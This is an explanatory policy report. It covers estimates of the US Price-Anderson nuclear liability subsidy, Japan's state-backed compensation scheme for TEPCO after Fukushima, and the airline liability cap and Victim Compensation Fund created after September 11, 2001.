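The Congressional Budget Office, in *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008), estimated the subsidy from accident probabilities and damage, without using insurance premiums. It took the probabilities from a federal study of the Surry plant in Virginia and the damage from a model of a release at Limerick, near Philadelphia. It valued each death at $5 million and each injury at $2.5 million. It put the subsidy at about $600,000 per reactor-year in 2006 dollars, less than 1 percent of the cost of electricity from a new plant.

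The published inputs give an expected cost of $15,000 a year, not $600,000. The office describes an accident that causes about $500 billion of damage and happens three times in 100 million years. To reach $600,000, it would have to happen about 1.2 times in a million years. That is close to the Surry study's upper limit for the rate of fires that kill more than 1,000 people, so the error may be in the description rather than the total. The office warned against treating the estimate as precise, and calculated that a figure ten times higher would add only about 1 percent to the cost of electricity.

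A French estimate of the subsidy by Karine Fiore was €3.3 million or less per reactor-year. It started from the probability of a core meltdown and reduced this by the chance that the containment would hold. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which reviewed the estimate, objected that it might leave out attacks, accidents involving stored fuel, and damage below €10 billion that still exceeded the operator's cover.

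### Calculations that leave out the odds

The largest published estimates show the premium needed to accumulate the full cost of a disaster over a set period, not the expected loss. In *Calculating a risk-appropriate insurance premium to cover third-party liability risks*, a study by Versicherungsforen Leipzig for Germany's renewable energy federation, Günther, Karau and colleagues (2011) put the damage from a nuclear disaster at about €6,090 billion, more than twice Germany's annual GDP. To collect that sum over 100 years, insurers would have to charge €19.5 billion a year for each plant, or €0.139 to €2.36 per kilowatt-hour. Over ten years, the premium would be €3.96 to €67.30 per kilowatt-hour.

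These premiums would accumulate the full €6,090 billion by the end of the period. At 2 percent interest, €19.5 billion a year reaches that sum in 100 years, regardless of how likely an accident is. If the accident had a 1-in-100,000 chance of happening each year, the expected loss would be €61 million a year, less than 1/300 of the premium. The upper prices are seventeen times the lower ones, probably because the lower ones assume that Germany's seventeen reactors would share one fund.

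Laureto and Pearce (2016), in *Nuclear insurance subsidies cost from post-Fukushima accounting based on media sources*, collected news reports that put the cost of Fukushima at $20 billion to $525 billion and divided this by the plant's lifetime output, which gave $0.22 to $5.78 per kilowatt-hour. This method treats the accident as certain and charges its full cost to one plant, whereas an insurer would spread the cost over the many plants that had no accident.

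The division also looks wrong. The figures imply a lifetime output of about 91 billion kilowatt-hours, which one 1,000-megawatt reactor would produce in less than twelve years. Fukushima Daiichi had six reactors, and the oldest had run for forty years, so the cost per kilowatt-hour should be several times lower.

### The dispute over accident probabilities

Engineers estimate the chance of an accident by listing the events that could start one, such as a burst pipe or a loss of power, and the safety systems that would each have to fail. For each sequence that ends in damage to the reactor core, they multiply the probabilities of its steps, then add the results. The Rasmussen Report, a federal study from the 1970s, estimated that core damage would occur once in 20,000 reactor-years. Trout cites a 1981 study that instead inferred a rate of about once in 400 reactor-years from insurers' premiums.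 A 1992 review of the accident record found the rate inferred from premiums more accurate.

Later experience falls between the two. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five core-damage events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, depending on whether the three damaged reactors at Fukushima count as one event or three. That is one event per 2,000 to 5,000 reactor-years. The most cautious engineering estimate in the study, one per 10,000 reactor-years, implies about one event over the same period. Premiums also include loadings for capital and uncertainty, so insurers may have believed that accidents were rarer than their prices implied.

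The engineering figures may be too low partly because they usually treat the event that starts an accident as independent of the state of the safety systems. *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) examines this assumption. A flood can violate it by cutting off a plant's power supply and disabling its emergency generators. If the power supply and the generators each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing in a given year and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million years. If the same flood causes both failures, they happen together once in a thousand years.

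However, p in the subsidy formula is the chance of core damage with a large release of radiation. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, which had no such release, cost insurers only about $71 million in claims and legal costs, far below even the 1979 cap. There have been two accidents with large releases, Chernobyl and Fukushima, which gives a worldwide rate of one per 5,000 to 7,500 reactor-years. In the $100 billion example, that rate implies a subsidy of $11 million to $17 million a year. The rate probably overstates the risk at American plants, which have the containment buildings that Chernobyl's reactor lacked, but two accidents are too few to estimate any rate with confidence.

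The size of the worst accident is just as uncertain. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) analysed the costs of past nuclear accidents and found that the probability of an accident falls very slowly as its cost rises. In such a distribution, accidents ten times as costly might be only five times as rare, so the largest ones contribute most to the expected loss, which is infinite unless damage has an upper limit.

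If no accident can cost more than ten times what Fukushima did, the average loss is about $5.5 billion a year across all the world's reactors. This is roughly $14 million a year for each of the 400 or so in operation, but it includes damage to the plants themselves and losses that fall below liability caps.

### Which damage counts, and who would have paid without a cap

An estimate of the liability subsidy should include only harm to third parties. Enerdata's *Fukushima disaster related-costs soar to US$188bn (Japan)* reports an official estimate of 21.5 trillion yen, of which 8 trillion was for decommissioning the plant. Without decommissioning, the total is about $118 billion. If a similar American accident had odds of 1 in 100,000 a year, excluding decommissioning would reduce the estimated subsidy from $1.7 million to $1 million a year. Estimates of third-party harm also depend on the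 value assigned to deaths, cancers that appear decades later and unusable land.

A more basic problem is that the formula compares the Act with a world in which operators pay for all the damage they cause, when in practice a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a company with one reactor is worth $10 billion and has an accident that causes $100 billion in damage. Without the Act, it would go bankrupt, and victims would receive its $10 billion and the $500 million from its insurers. Under the Act, victims would receive about $16 billion, and the company would pay only $166 million of that.

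The cap therefore saves this company at most $9.8 billion, not $84 billion. At odds of 1 in 100,000, that saving is worth $98,000 a year instead of $840,000. The victims are better off by almost $6 billion because the Act also makes every other operator contribute. Victims or taxpayers still bear the remaining $84 billion, so $840,000 a year measures the cost that nuclear power imposes on others. It would also measure the subsidy if the alternative to the Act were compulsory insurance for the whole loss.

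Geoffrey Rothwell emphasised this point when he returned to the subject in a policy brief, *Does the US Subsidize Nuclear Power Insurance?* (2002). He concluded that "there has been no direct subsidy" through the Act, according to *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights. He argued that the Act offered the public more compensation than ordinary liability would, since many operating companies were worth less than the cap. By then he also thought it was time to re-examine the 1990 method. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), a paper on liability for AI developers, concludes more generally that a cap well above what companies could pay, combined with compulsory insurance, can improve on unlimited liability.

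### The industry's reply

The nuclear industry denies that it receives a subsidy. Marvin Fertel of the Nuclear Energy Institute, its trade association, told a Senate subcommittee in 2002 that the cost of Price-Anderson cover "is included in the cost of electricity". Operators also bear the risk of owing retrospective premiums after another company's accident. If each of the 95 reactors has a 1-in-100,000 annual chance of an accident that reaches the cap, the expected cost of these premiums is about $158,000 per reactor per year.

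However, these payments cover damage between $500 million and the cap. Operators would have to cover the same damage under full liability, so the payments do not offset the $840,000 of expected loss above the cap. Within the industry, pooling shifts some of the cost from operators with more dangerous plants than average to operators with safer ones.

Some defenders of the Act have also argued that there is no subsidy until an accident exceeds the cap. Heyes answered that if the government offered to pay for his car insurance, he would be better off whether or not he crashed. The Department of Energy agreed in 1992 that the limits were a subsidy to the extent that they reduced premiums, but did not try to measure the subsidy.

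The industry's conduct suggests that the cap is valuable. Vice President Dick Cheney said that without renewal "nobody's going to invest in nuclear power plants", and a Canadian utility executive called Canada's cap a prerequisite for building the Point Lepreau plant. The Union of Concerned Scientists asked why the industry had fought for the cap for half a century if the low estimates of its value were right. One answer is that a company may pay heavily to avoid a small chance of ruin, and its lenders may charge more because of that risk, so the market price of full cover could be many times the expected loss. AIER (2026), a free-market institute, wants Congress to repeal the Act and privatise the regulation of nuclear safety and insurance, which would test whether the market price is that high.

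### The range the evidence supports

| Source | Basis | Estimate per reactor-year | Price year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell | Insurance premiums | $60 million, then $22 million | About 1988 |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes, American correction | Insurance premiums | $13.3 million, then $2.3 million | About 1988 |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes, Canada | Insurance premiums | C$0.67 million to C$208 million | 1995 |
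| Congressional Budget Office | Engineering studies | $0.6 million | 2006 |
| Zelenika-Zovko and Pearce | Probably Dubin and Rothwell | $33 million | 2001 |

The first two rows give figures for before and after the 1988 change in the cap. None of the estimates reflects today's cap of $16 billion. Adjusted only for inflation, the Congressional Budget Office's figure would be about $1 million today and the corrected American figure about $6 million.

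A reasonable range for the expected loss above the cap is $0.5 million to $15 million per reactor-year. The lower end corresponds to an accident causing roughly $65 billion of damage, with odds of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. Engineering studies taken at face value imply less than $0.1 million, but the record of core damage suggests that they are too optimistic. The upper end corresponds to a $100 billion accident at about the worldwide rate of large releases. A higher figure requires assuming either much greater damage or a higher rate of large releases at American reactors than the historical world average.

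Estimates of the subsidy for a 1,000-megawatt reactor range from 0.006 to 0.19 cents per kilowatt-hour. Generating a kilowatt-hour at American nuclear plants cost an average of 3.18 cents in 2023, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Nuclear Costs in Context* (2025), so the subsidy equals 0.2 to 6 percent of that cost. For all 94 operating reactors, it totals between about $50 million and $1.4 billion a year.

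## Fukushima and the Japanese state's rescue of TEPCO

Japanese law, unlike American law, does not cap what a nuclear operator owes after an accident. In March 2011 three reactors melted down at the Fukushima Daiichi plant of Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), Japan's largest utility. The company faced a bill several times what it was worth. The state kept TEPCO in business and advanced the money to compensate victims, interest-free. It is still collecting repayment from the whole nuclear industry and its customers.

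### The 1961 law

Japan's *Act on Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (1961) makes a reactor's operator liable without limit for the damage from an accident, whether or not the operator was at fault. Only the operator is liable to victims, and unless a contract provides otherwise, it can recover money only from a third party that caused the damage deliberately.

An operator must have ¥120 billion available for each site, about $1.5 billion at the 2011 exchange rate. It usually meets this requirement with two contracts. A private insurer covers ordinary accidents, and the government charges a fee to cover causes that private insurers exclude, such as earthquakes and tsunamis.

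The operator must pay anything above ¥120 billion from its own assets unless the government decides that aid is necessary for the Act's purposes, which are to protect victims and contribute to the "sound development of the nuclear industry". The Diet, Japan's parliament, decides how much aid to authorise. The Act does not specify the terms of the aid or whether the operator must repay it.

An accident in 1999 had shown that the compulsory security could fall far short of the claims. Workers at JCO, a nuclear fuel company in Tokai-mura, mixed enriched uranium in buckets and started a chain reaction that killed two of them. Within a year JCO had settled 98 percent of about 7,000 claims for ¥12.7 billion, but its insurance covered only ¥1 billion. JCO paid what it could of the rest. Its parent company, which a court later held was not liable, paid the remainder, but TEPCO had no parent company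 that could do the same.

### Why the disaster exemption did not apply

The Act excuses the operator if the damage results from "a grave natural disaster of an exceptional character" or an insurrection. TEPCO had a case for this exemption. The magnitude 9.0 earthquake of March 11, 2011 was one of the seven strongest on record. The tsunami reached the plant at 14 to 15 metres, but TEPCO had planned for 5.7. The water flooded the backup generators that powered the cooling system.

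There was also a case against applying the exemption. The shaking at the plant was only about 12 percent stronger than its design maximum, and tsunamis of more than 28 metres had struck the coast further north in both 1896 and 1933. Officials had long said the exemption was reserved for events like an earthquake three times as strong as the one that destroyed much of Tokyo in 1923. In 2012 the Tokyo District Court also read the exemption narrowly, dismissing a suit by a TEPCO shareholder who argued that the state should have applied it.

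The exemption would have left victims with nobody to sue, because the Act bars claims against anyone but the operator. The government would then have had a duty to take "necessary measures to relieve victims", probably at its own expense. TEPCO also needed aid, which the Act allows only for an operator that owes compensation. In May 2011 TEPCO asked the government for aid and accepted its condition that the company not cap its payments.

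### Why the government rejected bankruptcy

Before the accident, TEPCO had ¥13.2 trillion in assets, or ¥2.5 trillion after subtracting its debts. Early estimates of compensation ranged from ¥2.5 trillion to ¥4 trillion, enough to make the company insolvent.

If TEPCO had gone bankrupt, its bondholders would have been paid first, because Japanese electricity law ranked their roughly ¥5 trillion of bonds ahead of ordinary debts. Accident victims would have ranked alongside the banks, which had lent TEPCO about ¥1.9 trillion more in the weeks after the accident.

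If TEPCO's assets had sold for their full book value and the bondholders had taken ¥5 trillion, ¥8.2 trillion would have remained to cover about ¥5.7 trillion of other debts and the compensation, most recently estimated at ¥13.8 trillion. Victims would have received about 42% of what they were owed, and in practice less, because the book value included the wrecked plant.

Ministers also worried about the electricity supply and the financial markets. TEPCO served the Tokyo region, which was already short of power, and the contractors trying to stabilise its reactors needed to know that they would be paid. The company was also Japan's largest issuer of corporate bonds, so a default could have made borrowing more expensive for every other utility.

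These concerns justified keeping the company running, but not necessarily protecting its investors. Japan Airlines kept flying through a court-supervised reorganisation that began in 2010, in which its shareholders lost everything and its banks forgave part of their loans. The state could have put TEPCO through the same process and paid victims under a special law. Shareholders and lenders would then have absorbed part of the loss before customers or taxpayers did. Yukio Edano, the chief cabinet secretary, suggested in May 2011 that banks forgive some of their older loans to TEPCO, but the banks did not do so.

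### How the rescue works

The rescue rests on Japan's *Nuclear Damage Compensation Facilitation Corporation Act* (2011), which the Diet passed that August. It created a public corporation to pass money between the government and TEPCO. The Board of Audit, which examines the state's accounts, traced the payments in a report of November 2026, described in 日本時事新聞's *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院* (2026). The scheme has five steps:

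1. The government gives the corporation bonds that it can exchange for cash when it needs to. The total so far is ¥15.4 trillion, the legal maximum.
2. When TEPCO needs money for claims, the corporation cashes some of the bonds and passes on the proceeds. TEPCO records the money as income, not debt, so ¥11.5 trillion of support has not made it insolvent.
3. The government raises the cash by borrowing from banks for a year at a time.
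4. Every nuclear operator pays the corporation a general contribution each year, and TEPCO pays a special contribution as well.
5. The corporation hands its annual profit to the government, which uses it to recover the money it advanced.

General contributions have totalled ¥194.6 billion a year since fiscal 2021 (Japan's fiscal year begins in April), and TEPCO pays ¥67.5 billion of that. The special contribution varies with TEPCO's finances. It was zero for fiscal 2022, when the company made a loss, and ¥230 billion, ¥70 billion and ¥40 billion for the next three years. For fiscal 2025, TEPCO therefore owed ¥107.5 billion of the ¥234.6 billion total, or 46 percent, and companies not involved in the accident owed the rest.

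American reactor operators also pay for one another's accidents, but they know the maximum beforehand. The Diet imposed the Japanese contributions after the Fukushima accident, so the prospect of paying them could not have led other utilities to press TEPCO for better defences.

In July 2012 the corporation bought ¥1 trillion of new TEPCO shares, which gave it just over half the votes. It can convert its holding to raise its share of the votes to more than two-thirds, and TEPCO needs its consent for any reorganisation.

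Electricity customers pay part of the cost. Utilities can include the general contribution in their regulated prices, while TEPCO must pay the special contribution from its profits. In September 2012 TEPCO raised household prices by an average of 8.46 percent, mainly because it had to buy fuel to replace the output of its closed reactors.

A charge for using the transmission grid, in place since 2020, is also set to collect ¥2.4 trillion over 40 years. The government argued that earlier customers had benefited from nuclear power without paying into a compensation fund. It cannot bill them now, so present and future customers pay instead. Every electricity retailer uses the grid, so the charge reaches households whose supplier has never owned a reactor.

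### The bill so far

| Cost | Latest official figure | Main intended source of money |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation to people and businesses | ¥8.46 trillion, of which TEPCO has paid ¥7.94 trillion | Contributions from nuclear operators, partly through electricity bills |
| Decontamination | ¥3.76 trillion | Profit from selling the state's TEPCO shares |
| Interim storage of contaminated soil | ¥1.55 trillion | The state's energy budget |
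| Decommissioning | At least ¥5.83 trillion | TEPCO |
| Interest on the state's borrowing | ¥50.8 billion by March 2026 | Taxpayers |

The first three rows make up the ¥13.8 trillion estimate, which is about 115 times the compulsory security and more than five times TEPCO's net assets before the accident. By March 2026, TEPCO had paid ¥11.7 trillion of it.

The compensation estimate was ¥12.3 trillion in August 2021 and has risen with every revision of TEPCO's business plan. In December 2022 a government panel widened compensation for mental distress after a series of court judgments. TEPCO has since paid about 1.37 million people an average of ¥254,000 each under the new rules. It has also paid about ¥90 billion for losses from the release of treated water into the sea, which began in 2023 and led some countries to restrict imports from Japan.

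The government has recovered ¥3.58 trillion, or 31 percent of the money it has passed to TEPCO. It still has to recover ¥7.92 trillion, plus any further payments it makes.

TEPCO does not pay interest on this money. The state borrowed at almost no cost while Japanese interest rates were at or below zero, but rates have risen since 2024. At the March 2026 average of 1.287 percent, the auditors expect the state to pay about ¥102 billion a year in interest, twice what it paid in the first fifteen years combined. If the remaining ¥7.92 trillion fell steadily to zero by 2050, interest at that rate would total about ¥1.3 trillion.

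The auditors calculated when the state would recover the full ¥15.4 trillion, leaving out interest. The date depends on TEPCO's special contribution and the profit on its shares.

| Special contribution per year | Profit on shares | Recovery complete | TEPCO's total contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¥50 billion, then ¥100 billion from fiscal 2033 | ¥4 trillion | Fiscal 2050 | ¥5.14 trillion |
| ¥40 billion | ¥4 trillion | Fiscal 2054 | ¥4.53 trillion |
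| ¥50 billion, then ¥100 billion from fiscal 2033 | ¥1.05 trillion | Fiscal 2059 | ¥6.58 trillion |
| ¥40 billion | ¥1.05 trillion | Fiscal 2065 | ¥5.63 trillion |

In the first case, which uses the government's targets, TEPCO's contributions cover only a third of the total. The lower profit on shares is based on their average price in fiscal 2025, ¥615. The auditors' figures imply that the corporation would own about 3.3 billion shares after conversion, at a cost of ¥300 each. It would double its money at ¥615, but would need a price of ¥1,500 to make a profit of ¥4 trillion.

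That price looks a long way off. In January 2026 the corporation and TEPCO published a new business plan, 原子力損害賠償・廃炉等支援機構、東京電力ホールディングス's *第五次総合特別事業計画* (2026), in which they concede that they can't yet see how to reach the ¥4 trillion. To reach it, TEPCO would need a market value of ¥7.5 trillion, more than twice its value before the accident. TEPCO has spent more cash than it has earned every year since fiscal 2018, and the plan's forecasts show this continuing until fiscal 2028.

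Decommissioning makes the task harder. The ¥5.83 trillion covers only the costs TEPCO can already estimate, while a 2016 government panel assumed ¥8 trillion over about 30 years. Preparing to remove the melted fuel will alone take 12 to 15 years. Clean-up charges of over ¥900 billion pushed TEPCO to a net loss of ¥454 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Swings into Annual Net Loss* (2026).

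The plan therefore invites outside investors to propose partnerships. *東電「外部資本注入」／ろくな実績なき「横尾敬介新会長」抜擢の怪* (2026), an article in the business magazine FACTA, describes TEPCO as effectively bankrupt and lists SoftBank, KKR and Blackstone among the candidates. Any investor will want a return, which could compete with the state's claim on TEPCO's profits.

### Who lost money

TEPCO's shareholders lost most of their investment, but not all of it. The company was worth ¥3.2 trillion in January 2011, or about ¥2,000 a share. An investor who had held on since then was down about 70 percent at the average share price for fiscal 2025, and TEPCO has paid no dividend since the accident. Shareholders would probably have lost everything in a reorganisation like that of Japan Airlines.

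TEPCO's bondholders were paid in full and on time. Its banks agreed to keep lending but did not have to write off their loans. Lenders are well placed to question a company about its risks because they can charge a careless borrower more, but after the rescue, lenders to Japanese nuclear utilities have less reason to question them.

Compensation has not restored what many residents lost. In May 2026, more than 22,600 people were still evacuees, about 82 percent of them living outside Fukushima prefecture, according to 财新网's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026).

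### The court cases

Many residents sued the state as well as TEPCO, arguing that regulators should have made the company prepare for a large tsunami. A government body had warned in 2002 that a major tsunami-causing earthquake could occur anywhere along this part of the Japan Trench. In 2008 a TEPCO subsidiary used the warning to calculate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant.

The Supreme Court ruled in June 2022, by three votes to one, that the state was not liable. The majority reasoned that regulators acting on the warning would probably have ordered a sea wall. It concluded that the wall would probably not have prevented the accident, because the real tsunami was larger than predicted and came from a different direction. The dissenting judge thought regulators could also have required TEPCO to make key buildings watertight.

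Lower courts have followed this ruling. In September 2026 the Osaka District Court dismissed a claim against the state by 221 evacuees and ordered TEPCO to pay some of them about ¥90 million in total. They had asked for ¥2.9 billion and said they would appeal (张, *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*, Xinhua, 2026). In October the Tokyo District Court awarded 212 residents ¥63 million, or about ¥300,000 each (*日법원 "도쿄전력, 후쿠시마원전 피해자 212명에 5억 배상"*, 이데일리, 2026). Other evacuees had settled with TEPCO in August (*Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco*, The Japan Times, 2026).

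TEPCO's shareholders sued former directors on the company's behalf. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay TEPCO about ¥13.3 trillion. It found that they had known of the 15.7-metre tsunami calculation and could have prevented the accident by making important rooms watertight. No individual could pay more than a tiny fraction of that, so the judgment mattered mainly as a warning to other executives. The Tokyo High Court reversed the ruling in June 2025, holding that the 2002 warning was not reliable enough for the directors to have foreseen the accident. The shareholders appealed to the Supreme Court.

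Prosecutors declined to charge anyone, but a citizens' review panel forced a trial of three former TEPCO executives for professional negligence causing death and injury. The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in 2019, and the High Court upheld the acquittals in 2023. One of the three, the former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, died in 2024. The criminal case ended in March 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of the other two.

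### Did limited liability encourage dangerous siting?

TEPCO's liability was unlimited in law, but the company could not lose more than it owned. Its net assets of ¥2.5 trillion are about 18 percent of the current compensation estimate. In *Why Power Companies Build Nuclear Reactors on Fault Lines*, Ramseyer (2012) argues that this limit on its losses explains why TEPCO placed ten reactors on a coast exposed to tsunamis. He applies the judgment-proof problem to a whole industry. TEPCO would have kept all the profit from a cheap but dangerous site while bearing only part of the risk.

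Ramseyer contrasts nuclear power with industries whose victims are customers or employees. Workers who handle a dangerous material can demand higher wages, so the employer pays for the risk in advance. A reactor's neighbours have no such contract with the operator. Regulators could correct the problem in theory, but Ramseyer thinks they tend to favour the companies they oversee. Japanese courts almost always deferred to the regulators. Higher courts overturned the two decisions, in 2003 and 2006, that found a reactor unsafe or its safety review inadequate.

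The article also treats the disaster as predictable, since earthquakes of about magnitude 8 had struck the region in 1611, 1793, 1896 and 1933. This makes limited liability a weaker explanation for TEPCO's failure to protect the plant. If a tsunami that could destroy the plant came once a century, TEPCO would have had a one-in-three chance of being hit by one during a reactor's forty-year life. With ¥3.2 trillion of market value at stake, the expected loss to shareholders alone would have been ¥32 billion a year. A company that believed those odds would have moved its backup generators uphill to protect its own money. TEPCO's managers probably thought the danger was much smaller, or expected to retire before such a tsunami came.

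They had some reason to think so. The highest historical waves in the article come from Sanriku, a coast north of Fukushima where narrow inlets make tsunamis higher. In 2011 the water reached 38.9 metres in some places, but 14 to 15 metres at Fukushima Daiichi and only about 7 metres at TEPCO's other Fukushima plant, seven miles to the south.

Tohoku Electric, another utility on the same coast, provides a better test of Ramseyer's theory. It was worth ¥0.9 trillion, less than a third as much as TEPCO, so by that theory it should have taken less care. Yet it built its Onagawa plant almost 15 metres above the sea, partly because one of its engineers insisted on allowing for historical tsunamis. The wave there reached about 13 metres in 2011, and the reactors shut down safely. One plant cannot refute the theory, but it shows that companies under the same law made very different choices.

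Local politics may explain the choice of sites better. The Japanese government promised a community that accepted a reactor ¥39.1 billion in subsidies before the reactor opened and another ¥50.2 billion in subsidies and revenue over the next ten years. Ramseyer (2020), in *Nuclear Reactors in Japan*, concludes that towns have reactors because they applied for them to get this money. *Hooked on Nuclear Power*, an article on relations between the state and local governments, reports instead that a few powerful officials in Ōkuma, which hosts part of Fukushima Daiichi, took part in the negotiations, while ordinary residents had no say. In both accounts, reactors went where opposition was weak, and the ground there was not necessarily safe.

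Ramseyer does not recommend public ownership as a remedy. He argues in the 2012 article that politicians who run reactors also choose sites to win votes, and that most voters enjoy cheap electricity while a small group of high earners pays the taxes that would fund compensation. His point about taxes fits Fukushima poorly, because much of the cost has been added to electricity bills, which almost everyone pays. But if state-owned and private reactors would both be built in dangerous places, limited liability cannot be the only reason.

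The argument is strongest for rare accidents and for measures that reduce harm only outside the plant. Operators under the American cap also have little financial reason to take such measures, and removing a legal cap does not change this unless the company has the money to pay.

### Changes to the law since the accident

The Diet has left that gap open. When it amended the 1961 Act in 2018, it kept liability unlimited and the compulsory security at ¥120 billion per site, less than 1 percent of the latest estimate of compensation for Fukushima. The amendments require operators to publish plans for handling claims and allow the government to lend operators money for early payments to victims. They also extended by ten years the government's indemnity and aid provisions, which were due to expire for new operations at the end of 2019.

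In 2015 Japan also joined an international convention under which member countries pool money for compensation after an accident. The treaty keeps liability with the operator and exempts equipment suppliers. JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's forum, presents this as a way to promote nuclear exports and bring foreign firms into the Fukushima clean-up.

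## The airline liability cap and the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund

On September 11, 2001, hijackers crashed four airliners, killing 2,977 people and destroying the World Trade Center in New York. The airlines faced liabilities they might not have been able to pay. Eleven days after the attacks, a new law capped their liability, gave them money and promised federal compensation to the injured and the families of the dead. The government also began to insure airlines against future attacks.

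### Old liabilities and cancelled insurance

The aviation news site AVweb reported that American Airlines and United Airlines, which operated the hijacked planes, each had $3.2 billion of liability cover. Claims against them and other aviation companies later approached $30 billion, more than four times the two airlines' combined cover.

The airlines might have defeated many of the September 11th claims, because terrorists had caused the damage. Rabin (2003), in *The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund*, thinks passengers' families had a respectable case that the airlines had failed to secure the cockpits. Families of people in the buildings had a weaker case, since they would have had to show that an airline should have expected hijackers to crash a plane on purpose. Rabin nevertheless concludes that fear of the airlines' insolvency explains the speed of Congress's response better than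 any other factor.

The airlines also needed insurance for their next flights. They buy separate war-risk policies for hijacking and terrorism, which ordinary aviation policies exclude. The attacks caused insured losses of more than $32 billion, 30 times the previous record for terrorism, according to RAND's *Compensating the Victims of 9/11*. Aviation insurers gave airlines seven days' notice before cancelling war-risk cover for people and property on the ground, then offered to restore only $50 million of it, at a higher price. Aircraft lenders and leasing companies required far more cover. On September 21, Senator Patrick Leahy warned that every American airline would probably stop flying the next Wednesday if Congress did not act.

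The case for replacing the cancelled insurance was stronger than the case for capping old liabilities. An airline can keep flying through bankruptcy, as United did after filing in December 2002 and Japan Airlines did from 2010. But a bankruptcy court could not have supplied the insurance that planes needed to take off the following week.

### The law of September 22, 2001

Congress's *Air Transportation Safety and System Stabilization Act* (2001) gave the airlines two kinds of financial help:

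- Grants of $5 billion covered losses from the government's grounding of all flights and from the attacks themselves, up to the end of the year. Passenger airlines shared $4.5 billion according to the seat-miles they had offered in August 2001, and cargo airlines shared the rest. A carrier with 10 percent of the seat-miles could receive at most $450 million, and never more than it had lost.
- Loan guarantees of up to $10 billion were available to airlines that could not reasonably borrow elsewhere. The board in charge could demand a share of an airline's later gains. Borrowers also had to freeze the pay of most staff who had earned more than $300,000 in 2000.

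The Act then limited each airline's total liability for the attacks to the insurance it already held. The limit applied to punitive damages, which punish misconduct, as well as to compensation. Victims could not collect from an airline's own assets even if a jury found it negligent. All lawsuits had to go to one federal court in Manhattan. A legal commentator at FindLaw called this one of the largest changes to injury law that the federal government had ever imposed on the states.

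None of this help depended on how well an airline had managed security, but the cap did depend on how much insurance the airline had bought. An airline with $3 billion of cover could owe thirty times as much as one with $100 million for the same damage. A company that expected Congress to use this formula again would have a reason to buy less insurance. The Price-Anderson Act avoids this problem by setting the amount of cover a reactor operator must hold.

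In November 2001 Congress extended the same protection to aircraft manufacturers, airport operators and companies with a property interest in the World Trade Center. It also limited New York City's liability to its insurance coverage or $350 million, whichever was greater. Congress at first left out the private security companies that had screened passengers for the airlines, but added them a year later in section 890 of the Homeland Security Act, as the Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security Act of 2002* (2005) explains.

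The government could take over the legal claims of the victims it compensated and sue the companies itself. But the caps also applied to those suits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund of 2001*.

### How the fund calculated awards

The compensation fund was open to people physically injured at the crash sites and to the families of the dead. Claimants did not have to prove negligence. In return, they gave up the right to sue anyone except those who had knowingly taken part in the plot. Congress set no limit on the fund's total cost. The Attorney General appointed a lawyer, Kenneth Feinberg, as special master to run the fund, and no court could review his awards.

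Feinberg, Biros and colleagues (2004), in *Final Report of the Special Master for the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund*, describe the standard calculation for a death:

1. Start with the victim's past annual earnings, up to $231,000, which only 2 percent of Americans with an income exceeded.
2. Subtract taxes and the share the victim would have spent on personal consumption.
3. Project the remainder over an average working life, allowing for pay rises and spells of unemployment, and convert it to a present value.
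4. Add $250,000 for the victim's suffering and $100,000 each for the spouse and every dependant.
5. Deduct life insurance, pensions and government benefits that the family received because of the death.

For example, if the first three steps gave $1.5 million for a victim with a spouse and two children, the standard sums for suffering would raise this to $2.05 million. If the family was due $600,000 from life insurance and a pension, the fund would pay $1.45 million.

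Feinberg could depart from the formula in extraordinary circumstances, and did so for some victims who had consistently earned more than $231,000 and some who had survived for days or weeks before dying. Deductions reduced the fund's payments by $2.9 billion, or 29 percent of the losses it had calculated.

Families resented both the link to earnings and the deductions. Firefighters' widows asked why stockbrokers' widows received more. Families with life insurance objected that they got less than neighbours who had spent their money on holidays instead of premiums. If people expected a similar fund after every attack, deducting life insurance payouts would give them a reason not to buy cover, which is a form of charity hazard. Feinberg came to favour paying the same amount for every victim. Dixon and Stern (2004), in RAND's *Compensation for Losses from the 9/11 Attacks*, note that a flat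 payment would leave high earners responsible for insuring the rest of their income.

### What the fund paid

The fund compensated 97 percent of the families of the dead. In all it paid $7.05 billion, divided in the final report as follows:

| | Deaths | Physical injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Number of awards | 2,880 | 2,680 |
| Total | $6.00 billion | $1.05 billion |
| Average award | $2.08 million | $393,000 |
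| Median award | $1.68 million | $109,000 |
| Range | $250,000 to $7.1 million | $500 to $8.6 million |

Awards rose much less steeply than incomes. Families of victims who had earned $4 million or more a year received an average of $6.4 million, while families of those who had earned $25,000 to $99,999 received $1.5 million. The higher earners had made at least forty times as much, but their families' awards were only about four times as large.

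The fund paid death claims an average of 259 days after receiving the claim form. Running the fund cost $87 million, or 1.2 percent of the awards. The cost was low partly because nobody had to argue over fault and because Feinberg and his law firm worked without pay. More than a thousand outside lawyers also represented families for free.

The high participation rate is good evidence that the fund offered families a better choice than suing. It is weaker evidence that they considered the awards fair, because the same Act had made lawsuits less attractive by capping defendants' liability.

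### What happened to those who sued

The lawsuits lasted until December 2017, according to *The September 11, 2001 Terrorist Attack and Litigation Aftermath* by Barry and Kwarta (2019), two lawyers who worked on American Airlines' defence.

In 2003 the judge, Alvin Hellerstein, refused to dismiss claims by victims who had been on the ground. He held that the airlines were best placed to prevent the harm because they ran passenger screening, and that a hijacking could foreseeably endanger people below. He did not decide whether the airlines had been careless, and no jury did either, because the cases settled before trial.

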